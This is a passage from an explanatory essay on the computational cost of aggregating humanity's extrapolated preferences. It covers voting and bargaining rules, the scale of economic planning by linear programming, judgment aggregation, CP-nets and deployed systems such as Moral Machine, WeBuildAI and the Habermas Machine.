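B wins. If we remove C and stretch the scales again, the first two people give A 1 and B 0, the third does the reverse, and A wins by 2 to 1. So if C is a catastrophe that everyone ranks last, the machine's choice between A and B depends on whether the list includes C.

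*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Arrow's impossibility theorem is a problem for extrapolated volition even if people have utilities, because Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had proved a version for utilities in 1977. Qiaochu Yuan replied that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant. Kalai and Schmeidler treat two utility functions as the same if they differ only in their zero point and unit, so the scales have to be standardized before utilities are added. Yuan thought the standardized sum violates only their requirement that removing some alternatives leave the collective preferences among the rest unchanged. The table shows such a violation.

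Fixing everyone's units in advance avoids that failure, but Yuan warned that it allows *utility monsters*, Robert Nozick's name for beings who gain so much from everything they get that the sum favours them over everyone else. Another commenter, Gwern, pointed out that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters, much as they have one to stuff ballot boxes. Extrapolating only people who already exist might remove some of that incentive. But whoever sets the units could still turn someone into a utility monster by measuring that person's utility in very small units, which makes the numbers large.

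Utility monsters also make sampling unreliable. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality a random sample of about 15,300 people is enough to estimate the average utility of each of 1,000 alternatives to within 0.02, with 99% confidence overall. If utilities have no upper limit, a few people could determine the total, and a random sample would probably miss them.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money. Suppose there are ten equally important questions, and the 60% spread their money evenly while the 10% spend everything on one question. The minority wins that question, with 10% of all the money against 6%, and has no say in the other nine. Yudkowsky also thought people might have to pay to prevent alternatives, not just to bring them about. Removing an alternative could then change the result,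 because people who had spent money to stop it could spend that money on something else. He considered this morally right.

### Multiplying gains and helping the worst-off

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution doesn't need a common unit. It measures how much each person gains compared with a fallback outcome, multiplies everyone's gains and picks the alternative with the largest product. Measuring one person's utility in units a seventh the size multiplies every product by seven, so the choice stays the same. For a list of alternatives, a computer can add the logarithms of the gains instead of multiplying the gains, which again takes about n × m steps.

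Suppose each member of the 60% gains 10 from X and 9 from Y over the fallback, while each member of the 10% gains 1 from X and 2 from Y. The majority's advantage for X is 0.6 × ln(10/9), or 0.063, and the minority's advantage for Y is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, so Y wins, whatever units anyone uses. But if the fallback were 10 units worse for the minority, they would gain 11 from X and 12 from Y, their advantage for Y would shrink to 0.009, and X would win. The designers would therefore have to choose a fallback, such as the present world or the world as it would become without the machine. They would also have to deal with vetoes, because an alternative that leaves even one of 8.2 billion people with no gain has a product of zero.

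*Leximin* chooses the alternative whose worst-off person is best off, breaks ties by the second worst-off person, and so on. This requires comparing how well off different people are. Finding the worst-off person under each alternative takes n × m steps, and sorting the whole population to break ties takes about 33 times as many. Leximin ignores how many people gain and how much, so a tiny benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to billions of others who remain better off than that person.

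Both rules can still be tractable without a short list of alternatives if the machine may choose any lottery over them. Finding the best Nash product is then a *convex program*, a kind of optimization problem in which any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Leximin becomes a series of linear programs. The first maximizes the lowest expected utility, and each later one fixes the utilities that can't go any higher and maximizes the lowest of the rest.

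The same methods work for dividing goods such as land or electricity. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied a convex program of this kind in 1959. When each person's utility is proportional to the amounts they receive, the division with the largest Nash product is what people would buy in a market where everyone has the same amount of money. For such goods, Nash's rule is close to Yudkowsky's auction.

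Indivisible goods are much harder to share. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on the value of every object in a collection. Both rules then require finding the most equal split, and deciding whether an exactly equal split exists is the partition problem, which Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Maximizing the plain sum is still easy when the value of each object to a person doesn't depend on which other objects they get, because the machine can give each object to whoever values it most.

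Approximation helps somewhat. In 2015 Richard Cole and Vasilis Gkatzelis found a polynomial-time method that comes within a factor of about 2.9 of the best Nash result, measured by the geometric mean of people's utilities. Euiwoong Lee later proved that getting within some fixed factor above 1 is NP-hard. Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved in 2005 that when the goal is to maximize the worst-off person's utility, guaranteeing any factor below 2 is NP-hard.

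### Searching for the best plan

Even if a machine were given the value to humanity of every good and service, it would still have to find the best way to produce them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, argued that this search is infeasible for a national economy. His essay discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planners, and uses linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed to plan production.

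In a linear program of this kind, a plan is a list of quantities to produce. Each quantity has a weight for how much one unit is worth, and the aim is the largest weighted sum. Constraints keep the plan from using more labour, cloth or electricity than there is. For *v* quantities and *c* constraints, Shalizi gives the best guaranteed number of steps for getting within ε of the optimum as proportional to

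(v + c)^(3/2) × v² × log(1/ε).

When *v* is large, this grows at least as fast as v^3.5. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. Shalizi says that good software in 2012 could solve a program with that many variables in a few minutes, and he generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is a different product from a coat in Moscow, so he multiplies the number of variables by a thousand locations. That multiplies the work by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so computing a single plan would take roughly a thousand years.

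Shalizi considers several ways to reduce the work of computing an economic plan. Settling for an approximate plan saves little computation according to the formula, because the error tolerance ε appears only inside a logarithm. Accepting a plan within 10% of the best instead of 1% only halves the work. Computing just the right prices and letting firms do the rest is, with any known method, as hard as computing the plan. Splitting the economy into independent parts fails because everything needs labour.

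Real production is also often nonlinear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew no matter how little it carries, and nobody has a fast general method for problems with such fixed costs.

Readers soon applied the argument to extrapolated volition. One became much less confident that it could be computationally tractable, since it seemed at least as hard as planning one nation's resources. Another, who worked on optimization methods, answered that the machine should settle for a good plan instead of the best one, because good plans often take far less computation to find. Others cited past progress, noting that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. One reader thought the harder part was finding the right method for extrapolating and combining volitions, and that anyone who had it could then look for feasible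 approximations.

The objection about the recipe is a good one, and the search is arguably not an aggregation problem. A machine serving only one person would have the same constraints and number of variables. Serving billions of people adds only the work of combining their weights. If everyone has a weight for each of 12 billion quantities, that takes about 10²⁰ additions, or around four months on ten thousand processors. It would take much less if most weights were zero or the machine used a sample.

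Accepting a good plan has also proved more practical than Shalizi's formula implied. The formula describes *interior-point methods*, which repeatedly solve large systems of equations and can run out of memory. *First-order methods* only multiply the table of coefficients by lists of numbers, so each step takes little computation and they often reach a rough answer quickly. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested one on eleven programs with 125 million to 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. On a single machine, it solved eight to within 1% of the best value in at most six days each. A leading commercial interior-point solver solved three and ran out of memory on the other eight, even with a terabyte available.

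In September 2026 Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, reported solving a program with 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than in Shalizi's thousand-year case. It took 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors (GPUs). The table compares it with three others they tried:

| Program | Variables | Non-zero coefficients | GPUs | Solving time |
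|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods moving from factories to shops | 13.6 billion | 40.8 billion | 76 | 32 minutes |
| Bound on the shortest tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easier version | 31.6 million | 125 million | 8 | 8 hours |
| Locating heat sources, harder version | 31.6 million | 125 million | – | not solved |

The number of variables evidently doesn't predict difficulty well. The largest program needed 4,600 rounds of calculation, while the easier heat-source program needed 935,040. The researchers generated the largest program artificially, with 34 commodities and about three coefficients per variable. A real economy, in which most products need many inputs, might behave more like the heat-source programs.

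The result does weaken another of Shalizi's points. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, he doubted that parallel computing would easily help unless the constraints had a special structure that economies probably lack. Deza and colleagues divided general programs among many GPUs, with mixed results. On a shipping problem, four GPUs took slightly longer than one to do the same 4,000 rounds because they had to exchange so much data.

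Special structure still makes large programs much easier to solve. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn matches users to items. Each user has a separate block of variables, and only shared limits, such as an advertiser's budget, connect the blocks. The computer puts a price on each shared limit, solves each user's block separately at those prices, and then adjusts the prices. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) notes that production systems repeatedly solve programs with billions of variables. Deza and colleagues mention an earlier solver that handled a structured program with a trillion variables, or about 120 for every person alive. Dividing resources among 8.2 billion people could have this form, as long as nobody cares what anyone else receives.

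A leximin lottery over a short list is also a linear program, but a dense one, because everybody has a utility for every alternative. For 8.2 billion people and five alternatives, it has about 41 billion coefficients, almost the same number as the largest program in the table. For 1,000 alternatives, it has 200 times as many.

Shalizi also suspected that looking for a plan above some threshold of value is no easier than optimizing, because a planner could find the best plan by raising the threshold until no plan met it. That argument requires a method that works for every threshold, but a machine that satisfices, as Yudkowsky guesses it should, could set a threshold it can already meet.

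In his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025), Shalizi still names scale and objectives as the two main difficulties of planning. By objectives he means deciding how much each good is worth when people disagree, which he calls a problem of social choice. A complete set of utilities on an agreed scale would provide those values, but it would not help with fixed costs and other all-or-nothing choices, which can make the search for the best plan NP-hard even when the values are known.

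### What rankings lose

If designers can't agree on a scale, they might use rankings and accept a worse result. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced *distortion* to measure the loss. It compares the highest total utility that any alternative offers with the total utility of the alternative a rule picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. This measure is meaningless if people's utilities can't be compared even in principle, because then they have no meaningful total.

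With no limit on people's utilities, distortion is infinite, because a utility monster's ranking looks like anyone else's. Now suppose there are *n* people and *m* alternatives, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Under the plurality rule, at least n/m people rank the winner first, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no alternative's total can exceed *n*, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that doesn't use chance can improve on that order of growth. Rules that use chance can reduce it to the order of √m, which for 1,000 alternatives means a factor of roughly 32 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

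Much better guarantees are possible when preferences reflect distances, a model Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proposed in 2015. People and alternatives are points in a space with any number of dimensions. Everyone ranks closer alternatives higher, and the best alternative has the smallest total distance from everyone. A person's distances to A and B can't differ by more than the distance between A and B, which rules out utility monsters. The model still assumes that one unit of distance matters equally to everyone.

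In this model, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose half the people rank A first, half rank B first, and the rule picks A. The people who prefer B might all be at B, two units from A, while those who prefer A are almost halfway between the two. The average distance is then about 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, a ratio of about 3. If the rule picks B, swapping A and B in the example gives the same ratio.

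In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that achieves 3. In 2022, Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler one, called *plurality veto*. Each alternative starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. The last alternative to lose its points wins. In the seven-person profile, A, B and C start with 3, 2 and 2 points. If people take their turns in the order of the table's rows, C runs out first, then B, and A wins.

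Plurality veto takes at most about n × m steps for n people and m alternatives, so a computer could run it for all of humanity. The Copeland rule guarantees a ratio of at most 5, but Borda guarantees only 2m − 1, which is 1,999 for a thousand alternatives. Rules that use chance can guarantee a ratio slightly below 3.

Yudkowsky's example also fits on such a map. Suppose the 10% are at Y, the indifferent 30% are at the midpoint between X and Y, and the 60% are just on X's side of the midpoint. A majority vote picks X, even though its total distance from everyone is about 22% larger than Y's. If the 60% are at X instead, nobody's ranking changes, but X becomes the better choice, with a third of Y's total distance.

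## What if the alternatives are whole policies rather than a short list?

Borda, Schulze and the other fast rules run in time polynomial in *m*, the number of alternatives, which helps only if *m* is small. A policy for the whole world settles many questions at once, and each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible policies. A hundred such questions allow 2¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for a computer to check one by one, even if only one person's preferences counted. Divisible goods are an exception, since linear programming can search all possible quantities without listing them.

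We also can no longer assume that everyone's complete ranking is already in the computer's memory, because one ranking of all these policies takes about 10³² bits. The machine would have to store each volition in some compact form, but most conceivable rankings have none. Real preferences probably have more structure than a random ranking, but the designers would still have to choose a form, and that choice largely determines how much computation it takes to combine the preferences.

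### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

The shortest useful record of a person's volition is their favourite policy, a list of 100 yes-or-no answers. Taking a majority vote on each question requires reading 820 billion answers, which takes about 14 minutes on one processor. This works well if the questions are unrelated, but if they are logically connected, the majority's answers can contradict each other.

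The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager gave the standard example in 1993. Three judges must decide whether there was a binding contract (*p*) and whether the defendant broke it (*q*). The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| Proposition | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a contract (*p*) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The defendant broke it (*q*) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
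| The defendant is liable (*p* and *q*) | Yes | No | No | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "p and q", each by 2 to 1. This is the *discursive dilemma*, and the study of how to combine logically connected answers is called *judgment aggregation*. Condorcet cycles are a special case. In the seven-person profile, majorities accept "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" but reject "A is better than C".

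Several rules repair the majority's answers by changing as little as possible, and they disagree about what counts as little. Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, compare them on a machine with four components. Everyone knows that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or components 2 and 4 both are. Eleven technicians give their opinions on which components work:

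| Technicians | 1 works | 2 works | 3 works | 4 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 8 to 3 | Yes, 7 to 4 | Yes, 7 to 4 | Yes, 6 to 5 |

According to the majority nothing is broken, which is the one thing everybody knows to be false. The repairs are:

- The **Kemeny rule** picks the consistent answers with the fewest disagreements with the technicians' own. It blames component 3 alone, with 19 disagreements. Blaming 2 and 4 has 20, and blaming 1 has 21.
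- The **Slater rule** reverses as few majorities as possible. Blaming 1 alone or 3 alone reverses only one, so these two tie.
- The **ranked-agenda rule**, modelled on ranked pairs, accepts majority answers from the largest majority down and skips any that would cause a contradiction. It first accepts that component 1 works. The next two majorities are equal. If it accepts that 2 works, it has to blame 3, and if it accepts that 3 works, it has to blame 2 and 4.

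### What the repairs cost

Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) proved in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that the Kemeny rule for judgments is complete for parallel access to NP, the same class as for rankings. The input for judgments grows with the number of questions, not with the number of combinations of answers, so having 10³⁰ possible policies doesn't by itself put the problem in a harder class.

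Some other rules are harder. The *Condorcet rule* accepts any consistent set of majority answers that would become inconsistent if another majority answer were added. Lang and Slavkovik, in *How Hard is it to Compute Majority-Preserving Judgment Aggregation Rules?*, showed that deciding which answers such a rule supports belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem in NP asks whether there is a solution that passes an easy test. A problem at the second level asks whether there is a choice with no valid objection, or whether every choice has one. For the Condorcet rule, an objection to a set of answers is a larger set that is still consistent. Even someone given the right set has to rule out exponentially many larger ones. The third level adds a reply to each objection.

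The 2020 survey finds that all eleven rules it covers are harder than NP, on standard assumptions. Six, including Kemeny, Slater, Young and Dodgson, are complete for parallel access to NP. The Condorcet and ranked-agenda rules are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and two rules that count steps between consistent positions are between the second and third levels. All these classes would collapse to P if P equalled NP.

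For the Kemeny rule, all of this difficulty comes from having to combine people. Each person's consistent answers are part of the input, so with one person the rule just returns them. With two people, it can return either person's answers, as with rankings. With three, it is NP-hard, because Peters and Madarasi proved it hard for rankings, which are a special case. Going from three people to 8.2 billion makes little difference. With 100 questions there are at most 820 billion disagreements, so a computer that could answer NP questions could find the lowest possible number by answering 40 such questions.

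Reversal scoring, a relative of the Borda rule, weights each of a person's answers by the smallest number of answers they would have to change to reverse it and remain consistent. De Haan and Slavkovik (2017), in *Complexity Results for Aggregating Judgments using Scoring or Distance-Based Procedures*, point out that no polynomial-time method can compute even one person's weights unless P equals NP. Finding the collective outcome still requires no more than parallel access to an NP oracle.

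As with rankings, actual profiles may be easier to aggregate than the worst case suggests. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo) develops practical exact algorithms for Kemeny and several other central rules.

### Preferences of the form "if x, then rather y"

Knowing a person's favourite policy doesn't tell us their second choice. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) records which value the person prefers for each feature of a policy, everything else being equal. That preference may depend on other features. If there are 100 yes-or-no features, and the preference for each depends on at most three others, 800 lines are enough.

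In the usual example, someone choosing dinner prefers meat to fish, white wine with fish and red with meat, and fruit after white wine but cheese after red. A computer can easily find the best dinner by choosing the main dish first, then the wine, then the dessert, which gives meat, red wine and cheese. This takes one pass through the features, as long as the dependencies don't form a circle.

Comparing two dinners is much harder. Is meat, red wine and fruit better than fish, red wine and cheese? The net directly compares only dinners that differ in one feature, so the computer has to find a chain of single improvements:

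1. from fish, red wine and cheese to fish, white wine and cheese;
2. to fish, white wine and fruit;
3. to meat, white wine and fruit;
4. to meat, red wine and fruit.

The wine changes to white and back, although both dinners have red. With many features, the computer may have to search through a huge number of such detours. If no chain leads from either dinner to the other, the two are incomparable under the net.

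*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) studies how to combine the preferences of many people who each have a net. Under *Pareto* voting, X beats Y if everyone prefers X. Under majority voting, X beats Y if more than half of all the people prefer it, so anyone who finds the two incomparable counts against X. The table also includes the case of one person. Its results are for nets whose dependencies form no cycles, with not too many paths between any two features.

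| Question | One person | Pareto | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does X beat Y? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is X unbeaten? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is any policy unbeaten? | Always | Always | Second level |
| Does X beat every other policy? | Polynomial | Polynomial | Second level |
| Does any policy beat every other? | Always | Polynomial | Second level or slightly above |

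In the first row, combining people's preferences doesn't change the complexity class, since comparing two policies for one person is already NP-complete. In the lower rows, combining them by majority vote greatly increases the complexity. One person always has a best policy, which a computer can find in a single pass, but for a majority it has to determine whether there is a policy such that, for every rival, at most half the people prefer the rival.

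Pareto voting avoids this because any one person's favourite policy is unbeaten. No other policy is better for that person, so none is better for everybody. This also makes being unbeaten under Pareto voting a weak standard. A machine could pick a random person's favourite and truthfully report that no policy is better for everyone.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022) found in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* that *rank voting* takes much less computation. This method counts the fewest single improvements that lead from a policy to each person's favourite, adds up these numbers and ranks the policy with the lowest total highest. Every question they considered about it can be answered in polynomial time. With yes-or-no features and no circular dependencies, the count is the number of features on which the policy differs from the favourite, because the computer can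 correct those features in order. In that case, rank voting amounts to a majority vote on each feature of people's favourites, and the rest of the net has no effect on the result.

Rank voting can badly misorder a person's preferences. If we leave out dessert, fish with red wine is this person's worst dinner, but it is only one change from their favorite, meat with red wine. Fish with white wine is two changes away, so rank voting treats it as worse, although the person prefers it. The same paper covers *max voting*, under which X beats Y if the people who prefer X outnumber those who prefer Y and also outnumber those who find the two incomparable. Under max voting, deciding whether any policy is unbeaten is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

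### Goals instead of complete plans

Some people may care about only part of a policy. In *goal-based voting*, each person submits a logical formula and considers all policies that satisfy it equally good. In *Goal-Based Collective Decisions*, Novaro, Grandi and colleagues describe three friends planning a trip. Ann wants to see the church, the museum and the park. Barbara wants to see only the park. Camille wants to see exactly one of the three and doesn't care which. If Camille has to name one and picks the museum, a majority vote on each sight selects both the museum and the park, so she sees two sights instead of one.

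One of their majority rules gives each person a single vote on each sight and divides it evenly among the plans that satisfy the person's goal. Camille has three such plans, and each sight appears in only one of them, so she gives each sight a third of a vote in favour and two thirds against. The church and the museum each lose by 5/3 to 4/3, and the park wins by 7/3 to 2/3. The friends visit only the park, as Barbara wanted, and Camille is satisfied too.

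The rule is fair and simple to state but very hard to compute. Applying it means deciding whether more of a formula's solutions include the park than leave it out, whereas a problem in NP only requires deciding whether a formula has at least one solution. The class *probabilistic polynomial time*, or PP, is defined by questions about whether more than half of all possibilities have some property. Novaro and colleagues show that three versions of the majority rule are at least as hard as anything in PP, which contains NP. With access to an NP oracle, randomized methods can estimate such counts closely, so the extra difficulty lies mainly in near-ties.

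Novaro and colleagues prove this hardness for a single person, so it doesn't come from the size of the population. Even when that person has a definite goal, it can be infeasible to work out whether most ways of achieving it include the park.

For *approval voting*, which picks a plan that satisfies the most people, combining preferences does add complexity. With one person, deciding whether a winning plan can include the park is NP-complete. With many people, it is complete for parallel access to NP, because the computer must first find the largest number of people that any plan can satisfy. Finding that number for 8.2 billion people takes at most 33 extra NP questions.

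### Deciding the questions separately

The restriction that needs the least computation is to treat the questions as independent and take a majority vote on each. This ignores every preference about how the answers fit together. If one friend wants to visit all three sights, another only the museum and a third only the park, the votes select the museum and the park, a plan that none of them wanted.

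A partial remedy is to settle the questions in a fixed order and let people's preferences on later questions depend on earlier results. For example, the friends could choose the main dish before they vote on the wine. This requires one order that suits everybody, and dish-first wouldn't suit someone who wants to choose the wine and then a dish to match it.

The *premise-based procedure* takes a majority vote only on chosen premises and deduces everything else. The judges would accept *p* and *q* and find the defendant liable, although two of the three think the defendant is not liable. When the conclusions are easy to deduce from the premises, the procedure is as fast as counting votes. But the designers have to choose the premises, and their choice can determine the result.

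A machine could also return the answers of the person who disagrees least with everyone else. One pass counts the answers to each question and a second scores each person, which takes less than half an hour for 8.2 billion people and 100 questions. The result is always consistent, and by the triangle inequality its total number of disagreements is less than twice the minimum possible. However, this method can't return a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

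### Limiting how the questions can be connected

The majority's answers are consistent if every inconsistent set of answers contains two that contradict each other. Any two majorities share at least one member, who gave both answers. That person's answers are consistent, so the two majority answers cannot contradict each other. The discursive dilemma does not meet this condition, because the majority's three answers are inconsistent together even though any two of them are compatible.

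*Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) looks for logical languages in which judgments are easy to combine. If each condition links only two questions, such as "if we use this software tool, we must buy the package", the majority's answers are always consistent, and the Kemeny and Slater rules return them in polynomial time. But two-question conditions can't express "if we hire both researchers, we need another office". If the language allows conditions of this kind, both rules are again complete for parallel access to NP, although the ranked-agenda rule with a fixed tie-break still runs in polynomial time.

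A more expressive language uses logical circuits in which parts joined by "and" share no questions. The computer can then find the best answers for each part separately and add up the results. When parts are joined by "or", the computer keeps the better result. With such a circuit, the Kemeny, Slater, reversal-scoring and ranked-agenda rules all run in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

This language can express budget limits. Suppose three measures cost 1 each, the budget is 2, and three people each want a different pair. Every measure has a 2 to 1 majority, but all three together exceed the budget. De Haan builds a circuit for such limits with about one node for each combination of a measure and an amount already spent. For 100 measures and a budget of 100 trillion dollars, counted in millions of dollars, the circuit has about 10 billion nodes, which take ten seconds to process at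 a billion nodes a second. Counting in cents would increase that to over 30 years, so the designers would have to round the amounts.

Any set of conditions can be turned into a circuit like this, but the circuit may be exponentially large. De Haan suggests building it before collecting anyone's judgments. The work of building it would then depend only on how the policies interact, and each additional person would add only to the work of tallying.

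Some rules remain hard even when the questions are completely independent. For example, a machine might minimize the number of disagreements with whichever person disagrees most, so that nobody is left too far from the result. This problem is complete for parallel access to NP. With only one person, the best result is that person's own answers, so here too the difficulty comes entirely from combining different people's answers.

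### Choosing a few general rules

The machine could also decide much less. Yudkowsky imagines a small set of universal background rules for people to live under, which is far from a complete plan for the world. If the machine may choose at most five rules from 100 candidates, there are about 79 million possible sets instead of 10³⁰. With 1,000 candidates, there are about 8.3 trillion.

Suppose everybody has a utility for each of the 79 million sets. Adding these up for 8.2 billion people takes about 18 hours on ten thousand processors. Because each person judges a set as a whole, the total accounts for cases where two rules are harmless alone but dreadful together. Comparing every pair of sets for everyone would take about 80,000 years, but using a random sample of some 51,000 people would cut this to about six months, with errors of at most two percentage points at 99% confidence.

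A few rules leave most questions open, so people would still have to settle those by other means, with the usual conflicts. Somebody also has to write the list of candidates, and a good rule that isn't on it can't be chosen. To evaluate a set of rules, the extrapolation has to predict what life under it would be like, and it has to do this 79 million times for each person.

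## What do systems that combine predicted preferences show?

Several systems already predict what people would prefer and then combine the predictions. They deal with self-driving cars, food donations, political statements and chatbots, and the largest covers about 1.3 million people.

### One model for 1.3 million people

Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a voting system for such cars. The system describes each outcome by features, such as the number of victims and their ages. It learns a weight for each feature from a person's answers, 14 on average. It then adds up the weighted features of each outcome to predict what that person would prefer in situations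 they have never seen.

Running 1.3 million models would take a car too long in an emergency, so the system averages their weights into one summary model. The summary model gives each outcome a score, plus random variation of the same size for all outcomes. Each random draw produces a ranking, and the share of draws that produce a given ranking represents the share of people who hold it.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after this step. If A has the highest score and B is any other alternative, each ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule must then count A among the winners if it treats all people and alternatives alike and never penalizes an alternative for moving up. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions, so the car only has to find the alternative with the highest score.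 The researchers tested the learning and averaging steps on artificial data, then ran the system on the Moral Machine data. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later studied which properties a rule should have in more general versions of this model.

With 20 features, the same method could average the weights of all 8.2 billion people alive in less than three minutes on one processor. But averaging discards the information that makes the Kemeny rule hard to compute. Majorities in the summary model always follow the scores, so they can't form a Condorcet cycle. If the seven-person profile went through this step, its cycle would disappear even though no one had changed their mind.

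Averaging can also give a minority less than a proportional say, the kind of worry suggested by the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 70% of people care only about one feature and 30% care equally strongly about another. If the outcomes vary evenly in both features, the averaged model picks the minority's preferred outcome in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. If the groups' priorities are almost opposite, with an angle of 150 degrees between their weights instead of 90, the share falls to about 13%.

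### Letting each person's model vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops to organizations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 23 people, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organizations, to build an algorithm that recommends recipients.

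Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. The researchers then fitted a weight for each factor. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but weighted sums predicted best. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. *WeBuildAI* reports tests in which 14 participants each judged 50 new pairs. The learned models predicted 83% of their answers on average, ranging from 56% to 94% across participants, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%.

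For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is simple and tolerates prediction errors. All but one of the participants they asked wanted the weight of a person's vote to depend on their role. On average, they gave the three employees on staff a combined 46% of the voting power, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The people who eat the food had no vote, and employees of the recipient organizations represented their interests.

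The algorithm takes about five seconds per donation, and a staff member chooses from its top twelve recommendations. In tests on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without increasing the distance the food travelled.

### Which rules tolerate wrong predictions

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for Borda. It models prediction errors as Mallows noise around each person's true ranking, so errors are most likely between alternatives that the person ranks close together.

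Suppose 60% of people rank X first and Y second among ten alternatives, while the other 40% rank Y first and X last. Suppose also that the predictions correctly order alternatives that are next to each other in a person's ranking 80% of the time. X and Y are next to each other for the first group, so a fifth of its members are wrongly predicted to prefer Y. The second group ranks them far apart, so almost nobody there is wrongly predicted to prefer X. X's predicted support is therefore about 48% instead of 60%, and Y wins the comparison.

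A larger population doesn't help, even if the errors are independent, because nearly all the errors favour Y. With 8.2 billion people, the wrong result is practically certain. Kahng and colleagues proved that this can happen under any rule that follows the majorities whenever they form a consistent order. These rules include Kemeny, Slater, Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs. Under Borda, the probability of reversing two alternatives shrinks exponentially with the number of people, as long as the alternatives' average scores are far enough apart. In simulations with 100 people and 40 alternatives, reversals quickly became rare as the gap between the scores grew.

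Borda tolerates prediction errors, but it can still give the wrong answer. For every 100 people in the example, X gets 540 points and Y gets 840, so Borda elects Y even with perfect predictions, although 60% of people prefer X to Y.

Majority rules can also withstand prediction errors when enough people agree. If every prediction about a pair is correct with probability at least 75%, an option that more than two thirds of people truly prefer is still expected to get more than half of the predicted votes. So in a large enough population with independent errors, the condition that makes the Kemeny ranking easy to compute also protects it from these errors. Errors that many predictions share, such as errors from a mistaken theory of how people change on reflection, could still reverse the ranking.

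### Alternatives written by a machine

Both of these systems choose from a given list of alternatives. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that many policy questions are too open-ended for a short list fixed in advance. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, writes its own alternatives. Each member of a small group, usually about five people, writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to draft new ones.

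In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results.

The Schulze method suits this task because language models often write nearly identical drafts, which don't affect its result. It also takes only about a million steps for a hundred drafts. The method can fail when predictions are wrong, but here people read the winning statement and can object to it. They would find it much harder to correct a prediction of their idealized preferences, which may differ from anything they now believe.

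### Training a chatbot as a Borda count

Chatbot developers also combine people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula a training method optimizes can act as an aggregation rule.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual method for training a chatbot on people's preferences, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

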